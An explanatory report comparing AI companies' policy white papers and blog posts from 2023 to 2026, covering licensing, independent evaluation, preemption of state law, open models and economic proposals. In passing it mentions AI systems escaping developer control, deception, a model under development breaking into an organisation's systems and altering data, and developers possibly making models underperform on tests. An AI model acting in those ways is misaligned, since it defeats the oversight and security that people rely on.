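# Policy white papers and blog posts by frontier AI companies

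## What company policy publications are

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, also publish documents about how governments should treat those models. They call these documents blueprints, frameworks, white papers or recommendations, and cover subjects such as safety testing, copyright, taxes and power lines. In this report, a "policy publication" is any document in which a company tells governments or the public what AI policy should be. A company can release one without outside approval, and would itself be subject to the rules it recommends.

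A typical case is the Economic Blueprint, which OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, announced in a blog post on 13 January, a week before a new US president took office. The post appears under "Global Affairs" on the company's website and lists its author as "OpenAI". The Blueprint, OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), is a 16-page PDF with a foreword by Chris Lehane, the vice president who runs global affairs, the department that deals with governments. Its proposals include nationwide AI rules in place of separate state ones, faster permits for energy projects, and federal help with financing infrastructure. OpenAI called it a "living document" and revised it within six weeks to add proposals on training workers. OpenAI also tied the release to a gathering in Washington on 30 January, where its chief executive, Sam Altman, would preview the state of the technology.

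### The forms, and where they enter lawmaking

AI companies' blog posts and blueprints are mostly for agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials and legislators think are worth acting on, and which solutions they know about, well before anyone drafts a law. Companies often publish a short post for journalists and the public with a longer paper for legislative staff and officials who want detail. A company's policy or global affairs team usually writes both. OpenAI's global affairs team, for example, wrote a 13-page paper in April 2026 on the economic effects of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes the economist Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, who thought the paper worth taking seriously as "an agenda-setting exercise". Similarly,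 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a post, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that introduces two longer frameworks, one on governing advanced models and one on the economy. Anthropic (2026) wrote the first framework "primarily with the US federal government in mind" and encourages other governments to adapt it.

Companies also submit comments and testimony closer to the drafting stage. A US agency can publish a request for information (RFI), a notice inviting anyone to send written comments, often before it has drafted anything. Many companies post their responses on their own websites, as OpenAI did when the White House sought ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025. These responses tend to be narrower than blueprints because they are written for an official with a list of questions. For written testimony, a legislative committee invites an executive, who files a statement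 and then takes questions, as Altman did before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Testimony is the only one of these forms in which the audience can ask follow-up questions on the spot.

Once a bill exists, a company can endorse it, oppose it, or offer support in return for amendments. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, about three weeks before the governor signed it in September 2025. An endorsement commits a company to more than a blueprint does, because anyone can read the bill's exact terms, whereas a phrase like "common-sense rules", which OpenAI uses repeatedly in the Blueprint, could describe many different laws.

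Congress often writes broad statutes and leaves federal agencies to turn them into specific rules. Under the usual procedure, described in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, and must consider the comments before issuing the final version. The agency need not do what commenters want, but a company that lost an argument in the legislature can make it again to a smaller and more technical audience.

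### Documents that look similar

Policy publications concern what governments should do. Frontier developers (companies working at or near the highest level of AI capability) also publish documents about their own practices and findings, which readers easily confuse with policy proposals. A safety framework sets out a company's rules for testing its own models and limiting severe risks. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which the Blueprint mentions as a step the company has already taken. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports how the developer tested it. A technical paper describes a method or an experiment.

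In practice, policy publications can be hard to distinguish from a company's safety frameworks and research. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, reports a worry that safety frameworks end up setting the agenda for regulation because lawmakers may take a company's existing practice as the natural starting point, though it adds that this is not always harmful. In March 2026, Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, an in-house body under co-founder Jack Clark that combines three research teams and aims to tell the public what the company learns from building frontier systems. Anthropic's Public Policy team is separate, and the company announced that team's expansion at the same time, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*.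 A legislator's aide reading an Anthropic publication may not notice which team produced it.

### Checks before publication

An academic journal normally sends a manuscript to researchers who had no part in the work and who judge whether the methods support the conclusions. The editor can then demand changes or refuse the paper. But students edit most American law reviews, and AI researchers post much of their work as preprints, which no referee has seen. Tran and colleagues sorted the research cited in comments on US AI policy into peer-reviewed articles and preprints, but explicitly declined to treat peer review as a measure of quality.

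Think tanks set their own review procedures. Some send drafts to outside readers, while others rely on a senior colleague and an editor. This report treats work as independent when neither the author's employer nor the funder has a stake in the policy, so a think tank with AI companies among its donors may not qualify, however carefully it reviews its reports.

A company's staff may check the figures in a post carefully, but nobody outside the company has to approve it before publication. The Blueprint has hyperlinks but no reference list, and it names no outside reviewers. Its claims may still be true, but readers have to do the checking a referee might have done. Peer review also couldn't settle every important question in the document. Whether federal law should override state law, for example, is partly a question of values, and referees could test only the factual claims involved.

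### Influence and capture

People commonly suspect that these documents help companies write their own rules. The academic term for this is regulatory capture, though people use it loosely. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. Under this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades a legislature to pass a law that serves the public well, or when a legislature passes a bad law without industry's help. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation desirable, because regulators need the technical expertise.

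Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard for capture that also requires intent. The industry must have knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, and its efforts must plausibly account for an appreciable part of the shift. Anyone alleging capture must first define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong. That is hard for AI, where the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation.

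Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission could be made useful to the railroads and would come to share their view as it aged. The letter shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Similarly, the Blueprint is evidence only of what OpenAI wanted in early 2025. Showing that OpenAI got it, or that the public lost as a result, would require different evidence.

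The classic account of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation much as they acquire anything else. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, firms want to use the government's coercive power to their own advantage. A rule that keeps newcomers out is worth more to them than a subsidy, which newcomers will usually share. Firms often get such rules because each has a lot at stake, while the ordinary voter loses too little from any single rule to study it. In AI, the fear is that governments will adopt a licensing scheme that established developers can afford and start-ups can't. According to Wei and colleagues, this is what most people in AI governance mean by "capture".

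Stigler's own evidence shows how difficult the charge is to prove. He found that states with shorter rail hauls set tighter limits on trucks, and inferred that railroads were suppressing competition where trucks threatened them most. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that states with long hauls may have fewer people. Heavy trucks do less harm on emptier roads, so the tighter limits elsewhere could have protected the public as well as helped the railroads.

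Industry can also gain from weak rules or no rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it accounts for most of the recent alarm about capture. One of its tools is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federally supervised lenders. In the Blueprint, OpenAI asks for preemption that would exempt companies from state rules on the same risks if they work with the government on testing their models. Whether this would be corrosive depends on what the federal government required in exchange, and the arrangement OpenAI describes is voluntary.

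A determined critic can use the two versions of capture to find it in nearly any proposal, claiming that a company that wants strict licensing is shutting out rivals and that one that wants light rules is dodging its obligations. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll on this danger. All regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Examining outcomes avoids this problem but takes more work than inferring motives from a document.

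A narrower idea, information capture, fits published documents better. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used the term for gaining control of rulemaking through an excess of information. US agencies must consider everything they receive, so a well-funded participant can overwhelm them with technical detail until poorer groups give up. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, Wagner thinks this can happen without anyone intending it. Wei and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any shaping of what policymakers know, whether by framing the issue, withholding or selecting facts, or the sheer volume of information.

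At sixteen pages, OpenAI's Blueprint is too short to overwhelm readers, so if it persuades them, it does so by framing. It opens with the history of the car. In its account, Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag, and the British industry stalled, while American officials built roads and the industry grew in Detroit. Another author might have opened with leaded petrol, an example that favours regulation. A reader who accepts cars as the right comparison for AI is already partway to accepting OpenAI's policy.

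### Advocates and brokers

*Making sense of science in policy and politics*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, offers a more neutral vocabulary for what such documents do. It describes several roles that experts can take. An issue advocate tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices, often to one. An honest broker tries to clarify or widen them, and Pielke's example is a travel website, which lists the available flights without telling anyone where to go. The word "honest" is slightly misleading, since an advocate can be honest too. Pielke regards advocacy as fundamental to a healthy democracy and criticizes only "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if it were a scientific finding. He considers brokering a job for committees, because no individual sees an issue from enough sides.

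The Blueprint is open advocacy. Other publications are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page for the April 2026 paper, offers its ideas as a starting point for others to "build on, refine, challenge, or choose among", as an honest broker would. Anthropic's *Economic policy responses* comes closer still to that role. It sorts policy ideas by how badly AI might disrupt employment, and warns that they don't necessarily represent the company's positions. But the company still chose which ideas to include. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book on the subject, describes the honest broker as having no stake in the outcome, and no AI company can meet that condition on AI law.

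### The case for publishing

The best argument for these documents is that the companies know things nobody else does, such as how their models behave before release, what people use them for, and what the next generation will probably be able to do. A government that refused to listen would regulate without this information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on the dangers of hasty technology regulation, argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, but that the dominant companies supplying it have their own interests at stake.

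The more private knowledge a document contains, the better the argument supports it. The Blueprint contains little. OpenAI gives its user numbers (more than 300 million people, including 3 million developers) and mentions that experts have tested its models for national security risks, but doesn't give the results. An outsider could have written most of the rest, including the passages on flag-bearers and the federal tax code. By this measure, regulators have more reason to read system cards and usage studies, even though these make no recommendations.

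The other argument for publishing is openness. Lobbyists will meet officials whether or not their employers publish anything, but a published paper gives outsiders something they can answer. After OpenAI released its April 2026 proposals, Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that senators' AI forums had discussed the same ideas in 2023 and 2024, and that she had the handwritten notes. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper cover for "regulatory nihilism". Longer attacks followed, including Nemitz's *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (2026) and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*. OpenAI also asked for comments, receiving more than 400 by June, and offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work building on the ideas. Because the company picks who gets the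 grants, the published attacks are the better example of external review, meaning a check by people whose judgement the publisher does not control.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has fought OpenAI over state legislation, found the paper more concrete than its predecessors and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed out that a political committee whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president was campaigning against a New York politician who had sponsored a law with similar provisions. The paper made this complaint easier to make because it gave Calvin a published position to compare with the campaign.

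## What the documents propose for regulating advanced AI models

### Licences in 2023

The companies' boldest early proposal was to license advanced AI models. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new federal agency should license large models, and Microsoft soon agreed, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*. In Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a blueprint dated 25 May 2023, the company's president, Brad Smith, called for a new agency to license "highly capable AI foundation models", general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Developers would tell the agency about their tests and meet safety requirements before putting a model into use. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* raised the common concern that licensing could shut out newcomers, and noted that Microsoft already had nearly 350 people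 working on AI governance.

Microsoft also wanted licences for some data centres. An AI system that ran a power grid or a water supply would need a "safety brake", a way to switch it off if it misbehaved. It could run only in a licensed data centre whose operator could step in if the brake failed. In July, Microsoft (2023) pledged to support a licensing regime for highly capable models. In September, Smith told a Senate subcommittee that a framework from two of its members was "a strong and positive step" (Microsoft, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, 2023). The framework included licensing by an independent body.

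Google was less enthusiastic about licensing. It published a policy agenda in the same month as Microsoft's blueprint and, according to The Washington Times (2023), said it was encouraged to see countries writing new rules. But Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, said only that licences were worth exploring. He preferred regulators who already understood each industry, such as a health regulator for medical AI.

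### From licences to disclosure

By 2025 OpenAI was asking for much lighter regulation. Its Economic Blueprint that January offered voluntary cooperation on testing in return for preemption, and its March submission to the White House made a similar proposal. Lehane suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, a small government testing body, could be the main point of contact for companies (Insurance Journal, 2025). Google had also settled on a light approach. In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, Walker praised the US government's mixture of voluntary commitments and an executive order.

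Anthropic's post *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes a law that would require only disclosure, not outside testing. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and release a system card with each model. The law would also make it illegal to lie about compliance. This would help whistleblowers, because existing laws protect employees who report a legal violation but may not protect those who report a broken voluntary promise.

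Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would do more harm than good because methods for testing models go out of date within months. It said disclosure rules would stop companies from withdrawing information they had published voluntarily, and would give lawmakers evidence about whether they needed to go further. The proposal would have required little change from Anthropic, since it already had a safety framework, as did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. To spare start-ups, Anthropic suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

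### The proposals of summer 2026

Within a year, three of the companies published much fuller plans. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, and OpenAI (2026) condensed it into a policy agenda the next day. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework followed about a week later. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) came out on 25 June.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, then set out his own plan on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* goes further than Google's paper in several places. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) calls the essay a personal manifesto, so it shouldn't be read as Google's official position.

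Microsoft does not appear to have published a similarly detailed 2026 plan. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced voluntary testing agreements with the American and British governments, and Smith has given his views in interviews.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the rules cover | Developers using over 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Developers of "the most capable" models; no figure | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until a capability test replaces that figure | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores |
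| Risks to test for | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks, biological threats, deception, other high-risk areas |
| Who checks | Independent evaluators, perhaps government later | A federal testing centre, certified private assessors and annual auditors | Private auditors, reporting to an industry-funded regulator | A mostly industry-funded standards body, working with federal agencies |
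| What the public sees | Safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports, evaluators' reviews | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, federal test findings | Safety frameworks; audit reports stay confidential | Model cards, by encouragement |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, with a choice of designs | No | Not stated | Yes, once the tests prove reliable |
| Liability | Compliance gives no immunity | No "blanket" protection | Not stated | Not stated |
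| State law | Override narrowly, and only with a federal law at least as strong | Override on frontier safety once a federal framework exists | Federal government leads; no explicit override | Not stated |

### Who and what the rules would cover

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a rough guide to a model's power. Anthropic combines this measure with a test of company size, so a small firm that trained a large model would be exempt until its revenue or research budget grew enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies the rules would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and "potentially Meta". Microsoft is not listed, although it describes some of its models as frontier models. Anthropic's revenue threshold is five times the figure it suggested in 2025.

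Google's starting threshold for computing power is ten times Anthropic's and applies regardless of company size. Google calls computing power both too broad and too narrow a measure of risk, and wants it promptly replaced with a test of what models can do. Anthropic expects that dangerous models will take less computing power to train over time, which would let some fall below a fixed threshold.

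Hassabis would classify models by their capabilities from the start. A model would count as frontier-class if it met certain scores on tests that a standards body kept up to date. This would catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train, but a developer could not be sure the rules applied until it had trained and tested its model. Developers might also have a reason to make their models score badly. Hassabis suggests that the "Frontier Lab" label would carry prestige, but that may be a weak incentive for a company facing a 30-day review.

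The companies' proposals also cover different risks. Google's capability standard would cover help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside its developer's control, which Anthropic and OpenAI both include. OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, potentially the most consequential safety issue of the decade. Anthropic includes a similar risk, automated research and development. Since its 2025 proposal, Anthropic has added this risk and cyberattacks to the list that developers would have to test for, and has removed chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

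Most of the pre-release checks would not cover a model that a company used only internally. OpenAI and Anthropic propose ways to close this gap, but Google's paper does not. OpenAI wants outside assessors to review powerful internal systems periodically. Anthropic would require developers to cover internal models in their regular risk reports if those models were substantially riskier than the public ones.

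### Who would do the checking

The proposals distinguish evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, from audits. An audit, as Google first uses the term, checks whether a company followed its own published procedures, so a company with a lax safety framework could pass by following it.

Google proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. A FARO could pay market salaries, hire people with security clearances and change its rules faster than a government department. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents. Companies could respond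 to the findings before the report became final, and only the FARO would receive the report. Checks on the models themselves would begin once the FARO had agreed on standards.

It isn't clear whether companies would have to take part. Google describes FARO-type bodies as writing and enforcing binding rules, but says labs "could" hire auditors while national benchmarks are pending. Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, the post announcing the paper.

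Google's list of precedents also leaves open what kind of AI regulator Congress would create, because the bodies on it are very different. One is the American Medical Association, a voluntary membership organisation that does not license doctors. Another is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose members are appointed by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

OpenAI would give the main role in regulating advanced AI to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre and successor to the AI Safety Institute. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. Private auditors would check compliance each year, and CAISI-certified assessors would examine developers' technical work. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that the White House had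 just put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, whereas OpenAI wanted civilian scientists to do this.

OpenAI's proposed mandatory evaluation has two large exceptions. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI does not say who would decide that. After that, if CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A deadline is reasonable, since otherwise a slow agency could hold up a product indefinitely. But under this exception, Congress could in practice cancel the evaluations by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law that requires them.

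Anthropic's proposal would rely on private evaluators at first, because the company thinks a government agency isn't yet ready to do the work. Each developer would have to engage at least one evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. The evaluator could generally publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

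Anthropic also acknowledges that, under its plan, developers may shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones in important cases, and that a pooled industry fund could pay them. These are only suggestions, so a legislature could adopt Anthropic's basic requirement and still let each company choose and pay its own evaluator.

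### Whether anyone could stop a release

Of the companies, OpenAI most clearly leaves the final decision to release a model with the developer. Under its proposal, CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and explain its response. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quotes one reader's complaint that it is unclear what should happen if the tests suggest a model is too dangerous. OpenAI does want "enforceable consequences" for companies that break their safety obligations, but it doesn't say whether releasing a model against CAISI's advice would break one.

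Anthropic says that government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The main option it offers would let an agency act if it found any of four failures:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

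The agency could then fine the company, stop it from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares Anthropic's approach to the Federal Aviation Administration's. But aviation regulators approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers, while Anthropic's approach doesn't require approval before release. The developer would publish its system card on release, and the evaluator would review the company's regular risk report, so a new model could reach the public before any outsider had assessed it.

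Anthropic also offers ways to limit the agency's power. Under one, if the developer and its evaluator both thought a model was safe, the agency could overrule them only by showing that the evaluation was inadequate. Another would make the agency go to court for every remedy, with a faster route in emergencies. If a legislature chose both, the agency's power to block models would be rather weak, but harder for a government to abuse.

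Hassabis's proposal is the closest to the licensing proposed in 2023. Labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The standards body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if it thought one necessary. In *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers reports praise from Altman and from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Altman's praise seems inconsistent with OpenAI's plan from six weeks earlier, in which a failed test would not stop a release. He may have liked the idea of a standards body without accepting the rest of the proposal.

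The American government showed that it could block models without any of these schemes. In June 2026 it used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk. It then pressed OpenAI to limit early access to another model. In *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, Smith told Nolan (2026) that the government was right to act on the risk but "doesn't have the tools it needs". He also said frontier models need assessment before release. In the published interview he did not repeat his 2023 call for licences, and he asked for rules that would let businesses plan.

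That episode is a good argument for writing the power into law, even for people who want the government to use it rarely. Nolan found no published standard for either restriction. Under Anthropic's safeguards, the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and the developer could get a quick court review.

### Liability and state law

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from legal claims if it meets certain requirements. Anthropic opposes one for AI developers. Under its proposal, a developer that passed every federal check could still face a claim under state law, and passing would not create a presumption in its favour. OpenAI opposes only "blanket safe harbors", which would still allow narrower ones. Neither company explains how a victim would prove that a model caused the harm, or how a court should divide the blame between the developer and a criminal who used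 its product. Google mentions responsibility as one of the questions AI raises for existing law but does not elaborate.

The two companies also differ on preemption. OpenAI would let Congress override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once it created a comprehensive federal framework. States could still regulate youth protection, electricity and education. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposals, and even then only for specific functions, such as catastrophic-risk testing or the licensing of evaluators. If the wording were ambiguous, the state law would survive. For example, a state law letting victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack sue the developer would probably survive under Anthropic's approach, but under OpenAI's a court might well find that it regulated the same risk and was therefore preempted.

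*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision analysis of OpenAI's plan, warns against overriding state law before the federal government can do the work. OpenAI says the federal framework should come first, but a framework can exist on paper long before CAISI has the staff to test anything. Tying preemption to a working evaluation programme would solve this problem, but OpenAI doesn't propose it.

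OpenAI has softened its tone on state regulation since then. The July post *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) warned of "policy creep" and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) endorsed four California bills, one of which would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. OpenAI still preferred federal rules for such assessments, but would now accept state rules in the meantime.

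### Open models

Meta's best-known argument is for open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. In a public letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them, and that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The letter argued for leaving open models alone and proposed no tests or thresholds that a legislator could use. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to release.

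Open models are hard to regulate under any of these schemes because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's remedy of restricting a model in use would do little once it has been downloaded, so any check would have to come before release. Hassabis would apply his pre-release test to open and closed frontier models alike, and would give open-source representatives seats on the board. OpenAI and Google ask developers to secure only "unreleased" weights, which avoids banning open release by accident. Lehane says frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and adds that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. If so, capability thresholds would exempt most of them. Lehane doesn't say what should happen to an open model that does reach the frontier.

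### Duties for everyone else

Anthropic and OpenAI also propose measures for governments and other industries, arguing that no test will catch everything. Under Anthropic's proposals, companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, governments would stockpile respirators and spare parts for power grids, and the national cybersecurity agency would get funding to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws. Many of these measures would be useful even if AI progress stopped, because they would also help against natural epidemics and ordinary hackers.

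A few proposals would help the companies themselves. OpenAI wants federal agencies to ban from government devices any frontier system that has not had a recognised safety evaluation. This is a sensible precaution, but it would fall mainly on rivals that had not signed a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI, as OpenAI was among the first to do. Anthropic wants official channels for reporting "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Such copying can remove safeguards, and it also draws customers away from Anthropic.

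### The reasons for changing position

Anthropic gives the fullest explanation for its move. In the post introducing the 2026 framework, it says its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and concludes that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient". The change is limited, because Anthropic still doesn't want the law to specify particular tests. Developers and evaluators would choose them, and an agency would review the scope of the rules each year, so the proposal is still consistent with the 2025 argument about outdated standards. The Next Web suggests other motives, including Anthropic's coming share listing and a deal in Congress that might have overridden state laws, but these don't rule out the reason Anthropic gave.

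OpenAI gives a similar reason for its September shift. Lehane writes that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills but reconsidered after "the recent jump in capabilities". He cites OpenAI's Astra model and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. He also asks Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based rules before it adjourns, and wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop.

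Growing capabilities can explain why OpenAI became stricter in 2026, but not why it became more lenient before that. Altman asked for licences in 2023, yet by early 2025, when models were far stronger, the company was offering voluntary testing. None of OpenAI's four 2026 documents explains why it stopped asking for licences. Political opportunity may explain some of these changes. Khan notes that the June plan came out the day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

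Google also attributes its change in position to new capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. The change is modest, since Google praised voluntary commitments in 2024 and now proposes a supervised regulator whose first audits might still be voluntary. Smith instead argues in 2026 that the government is already regulating advanced models without clear rules, and that businesses would be better off with them.

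### Could a legislator draft from them?

Anthropic's framework is the easiest to turn into a bill. It has numerical thresholds, a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents, risk reports every six months, and a definition of catastrophic risk that largely follows California law. A drafter would still have to choose the agency, the size of the fines, and a meaning for "significant risk". The hardest choice would be how to block a deployment, for which the framework lists several options. It would also be hard to enforce the rule that a public risk report should lead readers to roughly the conclusion they would reach with all the company's information, because only someone with that information can check.

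OpenAI's proposals are more precise about institutions than about companies' obligations. OpenAI says whom CAISI's director should report to and suggests copying the hiring rules of an existing semiconductor programme. But it sets no threshold for the most capable models, no number of days for an evaluation and no penalties, and Khan criticises it for leaving "severe risk" undefined. It does tell Congress to start from three state laws that already have many of these details. One request in the September post is also nearly specific enough for a statute. It would require a company to notify an organisation in writing if a model under development broke through the organisation's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or data.

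Lehane's post says that OpenAI put Astra through an alignment-evaluation gate before using it more widely inside the company, but it does not ask Congress to require such gates. A press summary, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), makes the post look more demanding than it is by listing "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the things OpenAI wanted from Congress.

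Hassabis's essay sets out a clear principle, that models must pass tests to enter the American market, but gives almost no legal detail. It also doesn't specify who would decide when the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory. At the June 2026 G7 summit, the companies jointly offered a common framework for setting standards, which had a similar weakness. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the offer only after adding enforcement and places for government and civil society.

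Of these documents, Google's paper leaves the most details for legislators to work out. It names three departments that could oversee the FARO without choosing one, and it doesn't say how many board seats the industry would get or what would happen to a lab that failed an audit. Two of its other proposals are specific enough to write into a bill quickly. One is for federal rules requiring chatbots to pause and show crisis resources when a user raises self-harm, and the other is for a ban on game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use by children.

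## What the documents propose for jobs, taxes and infrastructure

AI companies also publish proposals for the economy that their models may disrupt, including two from OpenAI. Its Economic Blueprint of January 2025 presents AI mainly as a source of growth and proposes public help in building data centres and power plants. "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", published in April 2026, deals more with who would get the money. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI acknowledges a risk that the gains will go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

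Anthropic released its Economic Policy Framework in June 2026, alongside its safety proposals. Because nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace, Anthropic (2026) sorts its ideas into three tiers by unemployment rate: about 5%, about 10%, and above any past peak. The two lower tiers contain measures that Anthropic supports now or would support in a deep recession. For the top tier, it lists possible new taxes and ways to redistribute income, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them.

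Microsoft, Google and Meta do not appear to have published anything as broad. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay electricity rates that cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and Google recommended ways to expand the American power supply in 2025. In his July 2025 letter on superintelligence, Mark Zuckerberg rejected the premise of most redistribution plans. He wanted AI to help individuals pursue their own goals, and criticised others in the industry for wanting to automate all valuable work and leave people on a dole.

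The three documents from OpenAI and Anthropic contain no tax rates, total costs or draft legislation. Their most specific figures are the unemployment levels Anthropic gives and the 32-hour working week OpenAI would like employers to try.

### A public wealth fund

OpenAI proposes a national investment fund that would give a stake in AI-driven growth to every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets". The fund could hold long-term assets in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI does not say where the money would come from, only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together "how best to seed the Fund". It also does not say how large the fund should be, who should run it or how much it should pay out.

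OpenAI's wording allows the fund to be paid for by AI companies' shareholders or by taxpayers. The companies could give the fund new shares, which would leave each existing shareholder with a smaller part of the company. Or Congress could use taxes or borrowing to buy shares on the market, in which case taxpayers would pay and shareholders would gain a very large new buyer.

If the fund held only shares in AI companies, the yearly payment would depend on four numbers:

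payment per person = V × s × r ÷ N

V is the combined value of the companies, s is the fraction of their shares that the fund holds, r is the fraction of the fund that it pays out each year, and N is the number of people it pays. OpenAI specifies only N, and only roughly, by promising a stake to "every citizen".

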